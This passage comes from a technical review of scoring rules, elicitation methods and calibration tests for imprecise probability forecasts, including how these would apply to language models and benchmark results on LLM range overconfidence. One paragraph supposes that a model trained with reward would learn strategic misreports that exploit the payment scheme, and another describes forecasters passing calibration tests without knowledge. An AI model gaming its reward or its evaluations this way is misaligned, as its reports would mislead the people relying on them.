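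Seidenfeld and colleagues combine the scores lexicographically, which means they rank reports by the lower-Brier score and use the upper-Brier score only to break ties. All reports with a lower end of 0.6 tie on the lower-Brier score, and the upper-Brier score then selects the one with an upper end of 0.8. Ranking by the upper-Brier score first gives the same result. A forecast of several events needs two scores for each event. The method also works for a forecaster who discards every report that is not E-admissible before applying Γ-maximin.

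Paying a forecaster this way is hard because a payment is a single number. If the payment is the lower-Brier score plus a thousandth of the upper-Brier score, the forecaster considers the worst case for the total, which is *p* = 0.6, where the best upper end is also 0.6. The forecaster therefore reports [0.6, 0.6], however small the second payment is. Tossing a coin to decide which score to pay has the same effect on a forecaster who works out the worst case for the whole arrangement before the toss. The honest report is best only for a forecaster who considers the two scores separately, with a different worst case for each.

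The method also requires a forecaster who compares worst cases. One who compares best cases would give 0.8 as the lower end and 0.6 as the upper end, and one who acts on the midpoint would give 0.7 for both.

### Asking for every acceptable forecast

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), change the question put to the forecaster rather than the scoring rule. They take any strictly proper score for a single probability and ask which single-number forecasts the forecaster finds acceptable under it. The answer is a set of numbers that depends on the forecaster's decision rule. The table shows what they prove for three decision rules, applied to the interval [0.6, 0.8] and to the coin from the trick-coin factory, whose chance of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4.

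| Decision rule | Belief [0.6, 0.8] | Belief {1/4, 3/4} |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | every number from 0.6 to 0.8 | 1/4 and 3/4 only |
| Maximality | every number from 0.6 to 0.8 | every number from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| Γ-maximin, with the Brier score | 0.6 | 1/2 |

E-admissibility recovers the belief exactly. Each number from 0.6 to 0.8 is the best forecast under the distribution that gives the event that probability, and no number outside this range is best under any distribution in the set.

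*Maximality* is more permissive. It rejects a forecast only if a single alternative has a better expected score under every distribution in the credal set. It rejects 0.5 for the first belief, because 0.6 is better under every distribution. But it accepts 0.5 for the factory coin, because a higher forecast would do worse if the coin favours tails and a lower one would do worse if it favours heads. Maximality therefore returns the closed convex hull of the credal set, which includes any gaps between the probabilities in the set.

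Γ-maximin returns a single number. Under the Brier score, this is the point of the interval nearest to 0.5. The forecast 0.5 is safe because its loss is the same whatever happens. For [0.6, 0.8], Γ-maximin returns 0.6, with a worst expected loss of 0.24. A forecaster with the vacuous interval and one who knows that a coin is fair both answer 0.5, so the answer carries almost no information about imprecision. The answer also depends on the score. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper score under which the safe forecast is about 0.577, so someone with the interval [0.5, 0.8] would answer 0.5 under the Brier score and 0.577 under this one. By contrast, E-admissibility and maximality return the same sets under every strictly proper score.

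Filling in gaps can distort a belief that covers several events. Schervish and colleagues imagine two experts who agree that events A and B are independent. One gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.8. An even mixture of the two opinions gives A a probability of 0.5, which rises to 0.56 if B happens. B is then evidence for A, which both experts deny. Schervish and colleagues prefer E-admissibility to maximality because maximality would include this mixture in the elicited belief and E-admissibility would not.

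The probabilities that Γ-maximin gives can depend on how one asks about a quantity. Suppose someone has no idea whether a number will be 1, 2 or 3. If we score each value separately with the Brier score, Γ-maximin gives each a probability of 1/3. If we instead score the statements "at most 1" and "at most 2", Γ-maximin gives each statement a probability of 1/2, which leaves no probability for the number 2.

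The method's weakness is that it scores only one forecast and does not reward a complete list. A forecaster who finds several forecasts acceptable can name only 0.7 and has no reason to add the others. Scoring a number drawn at random from the list makes this worse, because a uniform draw from 0.6 to 0.8 has an expected Brier loss 0.0033 higher than a forecast of 0.7, whether or not the event happens. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that some other forecast always beats a randomised one, so they exclude randomised forecasts from their analysis. Their results show how to interpret a cooperative forecaster's answers, but they do not give an uncooperative forecaster a reason to answer fully.

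### Drawing the decision rule at random

Singh and colleagues' method involves a decision-maker who uses the forecast to choose an action. A different action must be best for each possible probability of the event. In the simplest case, the action is a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff falls by the squared distance between that number and the outcome.

1. The decision-maker announces how they might turn an interval into a decision, and how likely each way is. For example, they might say that they will put a weight on the upper end and the rest on the lower end, and will draw the weight evenly between 0 and 1.
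2. The forecaster reports an interval.
3. The decision-maker draws the weight. With a weight of 0.25 on the upper end, they treat a report of [0.6, 0.8] as 0.65.
4. The decision-maker takes the best action for that probability.
5. When the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's payoff.

The random draw is needed because, under a single announced rule, other reports can score as well as the honest one. If the forecaster knows that the weight will be 0.5, then [0.6, 0.8] and 0.7 lead to the same action and the same score. If the decision-maker uses Γ-maximin, then [0.6, 0.8] and [0.6, 0.7] both lead them to act on 0.6. Singh and colleagues prove that a report other than the honest one can always tie for best if the announced rule is Pareto efficient, meaning it preserves any ranking of actions that holds under every distribution in the credal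 set.

They prove that when the weight is random and could take any value, only the honest interval is best. They also simulate a forecaster whose belief is the interval [0.4, 0.6]. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the forecaster can report 0.5 without penalty. Under Γ-maximin, several intervals tie for best, and with a random weight, only the honest report is best.

The proof assumes that the forecaster uses whatever weight the decision-maker draws to reduce their own interval to a single probability. A forecaster with the belief [0.6, 0.8] would evaluate the result as though the event had a probability of 0.65 if the weight is 0.25, and 0.75 if the weight is 0.75. Singh and colleagues build this assumption into the definition of the forecaster's expected score and do not test it. The assumption is strange, because the draw has no connection with the event. The next table shows this forecaster's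 expected Brier loss for three reports under different ways of evaluating them.

| How the forecaster evaluates a report | Report [0.6, 0.8] | Report 0.7 | Report 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the weight the decision-maker draws | 0.2067 | 0.2100 | 0.2200 |
| With the midpoint, 0.7 | 0.2133 | 0.2100 | 0.2200 |
| By the worst case in the credal set | 0.2533 | 0.2500 | 0.2400 |

Honesty wins only in the top row. Even there, collapsing the interval to its midpoint costs just 0.0033.

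Averaged over the possible weights, the report [0.6, 0.8] has a loss of 0.0933 if the event happens and 0.4933 if it does not. A plain 0.7 has losses of 0.09 and 0.49, which are lower in both cases, so the problem does not come from an unusual choice of forecasters for the other rows. Averaging over the draw turns the randomised score into an ordinary single-number score, and the impossibility theorems apply again. The method therefore depends on its assumption about how forecasters evaluate the draw, because randomness alone would not restore the incentive to report an honest interval.

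The assumption is more plausible for some forecasters than for others. A consultant might adopt a client's attitude to uncertainty as part of the job, just as a financial adviser uses the client's tolerance for risk. A credal set can also represent a panel, with one adviser at 0.6 and another at 0.8, and the draw then determines how much each opinion counts. But the method isn't necessary for a panel, since one can pay each adviser separately with an ordinary Brier score.

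### Matching the event to an urn

Economists usually measure beliefs through choices between bets. To find someone's probability for an event, they look for the share of red balls in an urn at which the person, knowing that share, is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on drawing red. They call this share the matching probability. It equals the person's probability for the event if that probability is precise, but if it is imprecise, the matching probability also reflects their attitude to uncertainty.

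A common model of that attitude is the Hurwicz rule, which values a bet by putting a weight α on its worst expected result and 1 − α on its best. Γ-maximin is the case where α is 1. If the forecaster with [0.6, 0.8] has an α of 0.8, the matching probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the event and 0.24 for its opposite. A forecaster with [0.64, 0.76] and an α of 1 would give the same two answers, and so would one with [0.5, 0.9] and an α of 0.65, so the two answers are not enough to determine α and the interval's two endpoints.

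Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, solve this by making the urn imprecise as well. Their urn holds 100 red and blue balls, with a stated minimum number of each colour and no information about the rest. An urn with at least 60 red balls and at least 20 blue ones gives red a chance between 0.6 and 0.8. The forecaster with [0.6, 0.8] is indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue. No other urn produces both indifferences unless α is exactly 0.5. The person's attitude to uncertainty affects the event and the urn equally, so it cancels out. The method requires people to treat an unknown share of balls the same way as an unknown chance of an event such as a cold night in Paris.

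Each participant first made a series of paired choices, one between betting on the event and betting on red, the other between betting on the opposite event and betting on blue. A computer used the answers to choose the next urn and stopped after at most twelve rounds. It then displayed the urn it had found on a slider with two cursors, one for the minimum number of red balls and one for the minimum number of blue. Participants could move each cursor to see which bet they would be choosing at every other setting, and could correct any choice before confirming. At the end, the computer picked one of the confirmed choices at random and the participant played that bet for €20, on top of a flat €10. If the bet was on an urn, the participant filled it by counting out the minimum numbers of red and blue balls and taking the rest from a container of unknown composition.

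Abdellaoui and colleagues ran three experiments with 233 students. In one, 101 students learned the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws from bags of 100 green and yellow chips. Each student went through the procedure for some bags and simply stated a lower and an upper probability for others, so the two columns of results for any one bag come from different people.

| Earlier draws from the bag | Median width, from choices | Median width, stated |
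|---|---|---|
| 4 draws, half green | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 draws, half green | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 draws, half green | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 draws, a quarter green | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 draws, a quarter green | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 draws, a quarter green | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The intervals inferred from students' choices were usually narrower when the students had seen more evidence, as honest intervals should be. Among students who saw bags with half the draws green, 49 out of 51 had a wider interval after 4 draws than after 100. For bags with a quarter green, 45 out of 50 did. About 80% of the intervals contained the probability a Bayesian would reach from a uniform prior. When the procedure had trouble determining a student's interval, it moved towards precise answers, so it is more likely to understate the widths than to exaggerate them.

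The other two experiments used daily minimum temperatures in Paris and Sydney and marks in two entrance exams that the students had taken. Of the 52 students asked about exams, 35 gave wider intervals on average for the exam with the less predictable marking. The difference between Paris and Sydney was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. Nearly all the students had some imprecise beliefs, as 230 of the 233 gave intervals with an average width above zero.

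Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated intervals are a fairly good approximation in aggregate, though too wide when people have a lot of information. That seems too favorable, because when half the draws were green, the median stated width was 0.5 after both 4 and 100 draws. Some students may have picked a round range such as 25% to 75%. Across students, the correlation between average widths under the two methods was 0.23, so stated widths are also a weak guide to which individuals are more uncertain.

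In the temperature experiment, the researchers also collected ordinary matching probabilities for Paris, which let them estimate α at a median of 0.80. The lexicographic score relies on Γ-maximin, so a forecaster with the belief [0.6, 0.8] and an α of 0.8 would do best under that score by reporting [0.64, 0.76]. The urn method would still recover [0.6, 0.8].

However, the method does not always reward honesty. An honest report is best for each choice on its own, but the report also determines which urns are on the list from which the computer draws. Suppose the computer picks each colour with equal probability and then picks an urn at random. For the forecaster with [0.6, 0.8] and an α of 0.8, the honest report is worth about as much as a 47% chance of the prize, while reporting [0, 1] is worth about as much as a 60% chance. This is because reporting [0, 1] makes every choice on the list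 result in a bet on an urn, and many of those urns are very favourable. Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that the best strategic report is always [0, 0], [0, 1] or [1, 1]. Only one of the 233 students gave such answers for more than half of the events. The slider may have helped, since it does not make this strategy obvious.

### Penalising two kinds of error

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, keeps a single-number score and gives up strict properness. Konek describes a belief by the bets that a person with that belief would accept. The forecaster with [0.6, 0.8] accepts a bet that wins $1 if the event happens and loses $1 if it does not, because its expected value is at least 20 cents at every probability in the range. If the bet instead loses $2 when the event does not happen, its expected value is −20 cents at 0.6 and +40 cents at 0.8, so the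 forecaster accepts neither this bet nor its reverse.

A belief can lead to two kinds of error. A type 1 error is accepting a bet that turns out to lose, and a type 2 error is failing to accept a bet that turns out to win. The forecaster makes a type 2 error by refusing the $1-against-$2 bet if the event happens, and a type 1 error by accepting the even bet if it does not. Konek's scores add up the errors over all possible bets, with larger penalties for larger losses and larger missed gains. A forecaster with a wider interval accepts fewer bets, which reduces type 1 errors and increases type 2 errors. A forecaster with the vacuous interval accepts only bets that cannot lose, and so never makes a type 1 error.

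If the score weights both kinds of error equally, in proportion to the money involved, it is strictly proper for precise probabilities. The Brier and logarithmic scores are special cases. If the score weights type 1 errors more heavily, it rewards caution, and some intervals become *admissible*, meaning that no other belief is sure to have a lower loss.

Konek works through an example with three outcomes. For a single event, the same calculation shows that if type 1 errors weigh *k* times as much as type 2 errors, the admissible intervals are those whose upper odds are *k*² times their lower odds. Odds here are the probability of the event divided by the probability of its opposite. The ends of [0.6, 0.8] have odds of 1.5 and 4, a ratio of about 2.67, so setting *k* to about 1.63 makes this interval admissible.

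However, the interval [0.5, 0.9] has odds of 1 and 9 and is admissible only if *k* is 3. The choice of *k* therefore determines the width, at least on the odds scale, and the forecaster's evidence has no effect on it. If *k* is 1.63, someone who believes the event has a probability of exactly 0.71 minimizes their expected loss by reporting [0.6, 0.8].

This would be a serious flaw in a payment scheme, but Konek's main aim is to show that, for any coherent imprecise belief, some reasonable way of weighing the two kinds of error makes that belief admissible and every incoherent belief inadmissible. That would answer the charge that imprecise beliefs are always defective in terms of accuracy. Konek says that the 2023 paper makes progress towards this goal but does not reach it. According to Singh and colleagues, Konek's 2019 paper introduced a family of scores, based on the Hurwicz rule, that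 vary with an attitude to uncertainty.

### What a language model would have to supply

All of these methods assume that the forecaster has a belief to report. The urn procedure needs up to twenty-four paired choices about one event, and they identify an interval only if they all reflect the same belief. A language model whose probability changes with the wording of the question would still produce an interval, but the interval's width might reflect the wording rather than the evidence. The same problem affects a list of acceptable forecasts collected over many separate answers.

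The methods also need a decision rule. A developer can describe the lexicographic score in a prompt and tell the model to reason by Γ-maximin, but then an honest interval depends on the model following the instruction, not on the incentive. Asking the model for a lower and an upper probability is simpler, and corresponds to the students' stated intervals, which carried no payment.

Training could give a model real incentives, but mostly the wrong ones, because ordinary training reduces the average loss, whereas Γ-maximin reduces the worst expected loss. The lower-Brier and upper-Brier scores are each strictly proper for precise probabilities, so if the event happens in 70% of the questions that a model cannot tell apart, training on average loss moves both ends of its interval to 0.7. The randomised score has the same problem, since training averages over the random draws, and on that average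 0.7 scores better than [0.6, 0.8] whether or not the event happens. Konek's scores would train a model to give intervals, but with widths that the developer chose.

Urns are difficult to use in training as well. A developer who simulates an urn has to use some rule to fill the unknown part, and a model that sees enough urns will learn that rule. The model then treats an urn with between 60 and 80 red balls as one with 70 on average, so matching an event to it no longer reveals an interval. The model would probably also learn the strategic reports that almost all the students missed.

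A developer can get around the averaging problem by training against a specified worst case. Suppose the training questions come from two sources that the model cannot tell apart, and on one kind of question the event happens 60% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. The developer could train the lower end of the interval on the lower-Brier score and the upper end on the upper-Brier score, using whichever source gives the higher average loss for each end. The formulas imply that the ends would settle at 0.6 and 0.8. The interval would then usefully show how much the sources disagree, but it would not show that the model has little evidence if both sources contain equally little.

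The evidence for these methods so far comes from forecasters other than language models. Seidenfeld and colleagues, Schervish and colleagues, and Konek provide theorems and worked examples. Singh and colleagues tested their score on a simulated forecaster and describe applications to machine learning as future work. Abdellaoui and colleagues tested students, who did not exploit the payment scheme, but that is little evidence of what a model trained to maximize its reward would do.

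## Checking probability intervals against what happened

One day's weather cannot show that a forecast of a 0.6 to 0.8 chance of rain was wrong. But a hundred such forecasts together imply a range for the number of rainy days, and the actual number can fall outside it. Checking for this can catch intervals that don't fit the outcomes, although the check is not a strictly proper score.

### Counting the events

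In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) calls precise forecasts calibrated for a batch of events if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Ten forecasts of 0.3, for example, are calibrated if three of the events occur. For intervals, *imprecise calibration* requires only that the number of events that occur lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper probabilities. For the four intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6], [0.4, 0.5] and [0.7, 0.9], the sums are 1.4 and 2.3, so the intervals meet this requirement only if exactly two of the events occur.

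A forecast that passes helps with planning. If each of 100 events would cost a company $1,000, intervals of [0.6, 0.8] imply a total bill of $60,000 to $80,000. This works because every event costs the same. If five of the events would cost $100,000 each, the bill depends mostly on those five, and a correct count of how many of the 100 happen helps little. Höltgen therefore asks for calibration within sets of events with equal stakes.

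A forecaster who gives the vacuous interval [0, 1] for each of 100 events always passes, because those intervals allow for any number of the events to happen. A pass therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how wide the intervals were.

### Groups the forecaster did not choose

Suppose we split 100 events into two groups of 50, and 30 events occur in the first group and 40 in the second. One model gives every event the interval [0.6, 0.8], and another gives every event a probability of 0.7.

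| Events | Number that occurred | Range implied by [0.6, 0.8] | Number implied by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70 | 60 to 80 | 70 |
| First half | 30 | 30 to 40 | 35 |
| Second half | 40 | 30 to 40 | 35 |

Both models pass on the whole batch, but only the model that gives an interval also passes on each half. Sorting the events by forecast would not have revealed this difference, because each model gives the same forecast for every event.

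But fifty events per half are too few for a firm conclusion. If every event had a 0.7 chance, a count of 30 or 40 in one half would be unremarkable, and the halves would differ by ten or more about 4% of the time. Höltgen suggests treating a precise forecast as a narrow interval, with a tolerance that can shrink as the number of events grows. With a tolerance of two standard errors, 0.7 becomes about [0.57, 0.83] for 50 events, which contains the observed frequencies of both halves, 0.6 and 0.8. With 500 events per half and the same frequencies, it becomes about [0.66, 0.74], which contains neither. Interval forecasts also need some tolerance. If the true chance in the first half is 0.6, the count will fall below 30 about 44% of the time, even though the interval contains 0.6.

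Höltgen also bounds how often a sample can be misleading. Suppose a method's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of events. At most 0.4% of samples of 500 events would show an average error below 0.05. For samples of 50, the limit is 57%, so a small average error in a sample of that size is almost no reassurance that the forecasts are accurate overall.

A forecaster who controls how events are grouped can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about them. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove this in *Faster online calibration without randomization* for a game in which the forecaster gives a narrow interval each day. An opponent may choose the outcome after seeing the interval, and the end closer to the outcome then counts as that day's forecast. The test groups days that have the same counted forecast.

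The forecaster wins by recording how often the event has happened on the days counted towards each probability value. If it has happened on about 30% of the days counted towards 0.3, the forecaster can safely say 0.3 again. If no value has a good record, there is always a pair of neighbouring values where the event has happened too often at the lower one and too rarely at the upper one. The forecaster then gives the interval between them. If the event happens, the day counts towards the upper value and raises its rate, and if not, it counts towards the lower value and reduces its rate, so either outcome improves one of the two records. With ten possible values, the calibration error after 1,000 days exceeds the built-in tolerance of 0.05 by at most 0.01.

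Passing a test on groups defined by the forecaster's own reports is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. A test on the whole batch can still expose bad intervals, but it cannot show that [0.6, 0.8] was a better forecast than 0.7, which requires testing on groups that the forecaster did not choose.

An evaluator who picks groups after seeing the outcomes can put all the events that occurred into one group, and every interval in it with an upper end below 1 will fail. The groups should therefore depend only on information available at the time of the forecast, such as the question's topic, source or stakes. Even then, no grouping is neutral. In *On the Richness of Calibration*, Höltgen and Williamson (2023) identify three choices about grouping that underlie any calibration score, and a fourth about how to combine the errors of different groups.

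### The trade-off with width

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, show that a forecaster can ignore relevant evidence and still be calibrated. In a version of their example, a forecaster knows only that two switches are always in the same position. After seeing that the first is on, the forecaster should be certain that the second is on too. But a forecaster who ignores the first switch and still gives [0, 1] for the second counts as calibrated. To rule this out, Grünwald and Halpern define *sharp* calibration. A method is sharply calibrated if it is calibrated and no other calibrated method gives sets that are never wider and sometimes narrower. Their definition compares a forecaster's updated beliefs with the original ones, not with outcomes, but the same idea is useful for a batch of events.

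In the example with two halves, any single interval that passes in both must contain 0.6 and 0.8, so [0.6, 0.8] is the narrowest possible for a forecaster who cannot tell the halves apart. A forecaster who can tell them apart could give the single values 0.6 for the first half and 0.8 for the second. The test therefore supports width that reflects variation between groups the forecaster failed to distinguish, not width that reflects thin evidence. If 35 events had occurred in each half, the interval would still have passed, but so would the single value 0.7, and we could not tell from the counts whether the forecaster gave an interval out of real ignorance or needless caution.

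Machine learning researchers face the same trade-off when they build models that output credal sets. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) aims for sets that contain the true distribution with high probability and are as small as possible. The method needs training data that include probabilities, not just outcomes, and such data are rarely available for one-off events. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, also evaluate their sets on coverage and efficiency, meaning small size.

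When only outcomes are available, one can test whether a credal set contains at least one calibrated forecast. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced a statistical test of whether any single weighted average of several models is calibrated. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary from case to case. Suppose an illness affects 20% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another. One model gives 0.2 and 0.5 for the two hospitals, and a second gives 0.5 and 0.8. No fixed average of the models gives the right probability for both hospitals, but using the first model at the first hospital and the second model at the second hospital does. With enough data, the older test would reject this set, but the newer one would not.

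Failing the newer test is good evidence that the set misses the true distribution, but passing is much weaker evidence that the set contains it. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge this by calling calibration a necessary condition. A set that always includes the event's overall frequency contains a calibrated forecast, even if the set does badly in particular groups.

### When good decisions and good calibration come apart

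In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) evaluate an imprecise forecast by the decisions it leads to. A decision maker uses the forecast to choose an action by Γ-maximin, and the score is the loss from that action once the outcome is known. The data come from several groups with different probabilities, and the overall score is the highest average loss in any group.

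If the forecast is the same for every case, no report does better under this score than the groups' true set of probabilities. Other reports can tie with it, so this does not contradict the impossibility theorems. But if a report differs from the true set by more than filled-in gaps, the true set does better in at least one decision problem.

Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration by imagining that the forecaster sells insurance against the loss, at a premium equal to the highest expected loss the forecast allows. If the premiums cover the average loss in every group, the forecast is *sub-calibrated*, meaning it may be too pessimistic but does not understate the losses.

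Their umbrella example shows how a forecast can be good in one sense and bad in the other. Getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 0.9, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1. In country A, 40% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 95% of cloudy days and 5% of sunny ones. In country B, 90% of days are cloudy, and it rains on 85% of cloudy days and 15% of sunny ones. The table compares an interval forecast that covers both countries with a precise forecast that uses country A's rates everywhere.

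| Forecast | Resulting advice | Average loss in A | Average loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.85, 0.95] if cloudy, [0.05, 0.15] if sunny | Always take an umbrella | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 if cloudy, 0.05 if sunny | Take one on cloudy days only | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The precise forecast scores better because its worst average loss is 0.029, compared with 0.059 for the interval. On sunny days, a person using the interval guards against a 15% chance of rain. That chance exists only in country B, where sunny days are rare, while the precaution is a nuisance on the many sunny days in country A. But the precise forecast understates the risk in country B, so premiums based on it would not cover the losses there. Premiums based on the interval would be sufficient in both countries.

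Fröhlich and Williamson found a similar pattern in real data. They used US census data to predict whether people had jobs, with the 50 states as groups. The imprecise forecast was the set of predictions from 50 models, each trained on one state. They tried four ratios for weighting the two possible errors. On test data, an ordinary model trained on all the states together had a lower worst-state loss than the imprecise forecast under three ratios, with the largest gap at 0.112 against 0.127. The imprecise forecast had the lower loss under the fourth, at 0.061 against 0.071. A precise model trained to do well in the worst state, with the same error weights, had a lower worst-state loss than the imprecise forecast under all four. However, the imprecise forecast was sub-calibrated in almost all cases, while the precise forecasts were sometimes far too optimistic.

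Whether this favours intervals depends on what the user needs. A person who only wants advice on what to do may be better off with a precise forecast built for that decision, but someone who must also set aside money for losses has a reason to prefer the interval. The results concern known differences between groups, and Fröhlich and Williamson leave open how to account for a forecaster's own ignorance. Singh and colleagues point out that Fröhlich and Williamson also consider only worst-case decisions.

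### An early test with doctors

By about 1989, researchers at a London children's hospital were comparing experts' ranges with outcomes. Their study, *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013), went online long after they wrote it. They wanted to help doctors diagnose heart disease in newborn babies over the telephone. Three cardiologists agreed on ranges for how often babies with each of 27 diseases would show particular findings. The researchers then compared the cardiologists' 999 independent assessments with data on 200 babies.

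The researchers scored the ranges by replacing each one with its midpoint, rescaling the midpoints where they did not add up to 1, and applying the Brier score. The midpoints were fairly reliable. Of 297 findings with a probability of 41% to 50%, 131 (44%) occurred. The worst problem was overconfidence. The cardiologists had ruled out 3,210 findings completely, but 74 of them occurred. Some of the mismatch may not be their fault, because they were thinking of examinations at the specialist hospital, while the data came from telephone reports.

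Taking the midpoints of intervals is reasonable for a single diagnosis because only the average probability matters there, but any score based on midpoints ignores the intervals' width.

The researchers instead used the widths to decide how quickly the system should learn. The cardiologists expected 30% to 40% of babies with one condition, hypoplastic left heart, to make a grunting sound, and the researchers treated this range as equivalent to having seen 91 babies, of whom about 32 grunted. In the data, 7 of 19 babies grunted, which moved the estimate only from 0.35 to 0.355. By the same formula, a range of 10% to 60% is equivalent to having seen fewer than four babies. If the first ten babies observed all grunted, the estimate would rise to 0.41 with the narrow range and 0.83 with the wide one.

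This suggests a better way to score ranges when cases repeat. The scorer updates the probability after each case, scores the new probability on the next case, and checks whether the range's initial width led to learning at a sensible speed. Spiegelhalter and colleagues say this would strictly be the correct method, but they had not yet tried it. The method also depends on how the scorer converts a range into a number of imaginary cases, and they admit their own conversion was somewhat arbitrary.

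### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of probability intervals should fix its groups before the outcomes are known and then report:

1. for each group, the number of events that occurred, the sums of the lower and upper probabilities, and the tolerance for chance variation;
2. the average width of the intervals in each group;
3. the losses from decisions made with the intervals and from the same decisions made with a precise rival, both on average and in the worst group.

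The baselines for an interval forecast should include the single probability that the same forecaster gives when asked for one, because the interval's midpoint may be a worse forecast and so too easy to beat.

Decision losses are worth the extra work because calibration errors can poorly reflect practical harm. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticises a common measure, the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, because it can jump when forecasts barely change. If a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 0.5 and half of them occur, the gap is zero. If the forecasts had instead been 0.501 for the events that occurred and 0.499 for the others, the gap would have been about 0.5, but few decisions would have changed.

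The two halves of 50 events show what the third item adds. Suppose each event causes a loss of 1 unless someone takes a precaution that carries a loss of 0.75. The user of the interval follows Γ-maximin, and the others minimize expected loss.

| Forecast | Average loss, first half | Average loss, second half | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.6, 0.8] throughout | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
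| 0.7 throughout | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 in the first half, 0.8 in the second | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.675 |

The interval does better than 0.7 in the worse half but does worse overall. The precise forecast that distinguishes the halves does at least as well as both everywhere. The interval and 0.7 lead to different decisions only if the precaution costs between 0.7 and 0.8, so an evaluation that tries only one cost could easily find no difference between them.

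## Tests of ranges that models give for unknown quantities

Since 1972, statisticians have had a score that rewards honest intervals for unknown quantities, although no single score does this for probability intervals. The score for quantities works because the endpoints of such an interval are two *quantiles* of a single distribution. For a 90% interval, these are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

### The interval score

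Robert Winkler's interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. If the stated confidence is 1 − α, the loss is the width plus 2/α times the distance by which the true value falls outside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose the true value turns out to be 230:

- [100, 200] has a width of 100 and misses by 30, so it scores 100 + 20 × 30 = 700
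- [80, 260] has a width of 180 and does not miss, so it scores 180

If the true value had been 150, the narrower range would have won, by 100 to 180.

Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the loss, and it saves 20 if the true value lies well above the range. The change is worth making as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper end is the 95th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 5th. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, prove this for a version of the score that uses logarithms. (If the forecaster's distribution has a gap at one of these points, several ranges tie for best.)

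This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns a forecaster with a set of distributions. If the 95th percentile is 200 under one distribution in the set and 260 under another, the forecaster has no single upper end to report, and the interval score provides no way to report both. A wide interval for a quantity doesn't show that the forecaster's beliefs are imprecise, since it can come from one exact distribution.

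The interval score is built from the *pinball loss*, which scores a forecast of one quantile. For a forecast of the 95th percentile, the pinball loss is 0.95 per unit of distance if the true value is above the forecast and 0.05 per unit if it is below. For the 5th percentile, the two weights swap. In the example, [100, 200] has pinball losses of 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 at the lower end and 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 at the upper end, and 20 times their sum is the interval score of 700.

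The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends this to an entire distribution. *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products* (2026) expresses it as twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) also gives it as a squared distance between two curves, the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the true value. For a forecast that puts all its weight on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

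### Ranges for facts and statistics

In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues published tests using FermiEval, their benchmark of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. The answers are rounded to a power of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. They gave 500 test questions to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all inexpensive even then, and limited each response to 256 tokens.

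The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly increased coverage. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% when asked for 95% and 64% when asked for 99%.

The models' interval scores were poor at high confidence. These scores are measured in powers of ten, and lower scores are better. A miss by one power of ten adds 200 to the score of a 99% range, and the three models' average scores at that level were 238, 319 and 322. Epstein and colleagues kept only questions with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so someone who gave that whole range every time would never have missed and would have scored 200, better than any of the models.

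Newer and larger models gave ranges that contained the true value even less often. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. A typical question is what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The answers come from survey data and mostly do not appear in print, so a model has to estimate them from what it knows. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

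The prompt's wording may explain part of this. The sample prompt asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually means the sampling error, often only a point or two either way. A model that followed that usage would give a narrow range even when its estimate was very uncertain. Hobor and colleagues instead blame the way models represent uncertainty. The estimates themselves were certainly part of the problem. On questions about percentages in a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

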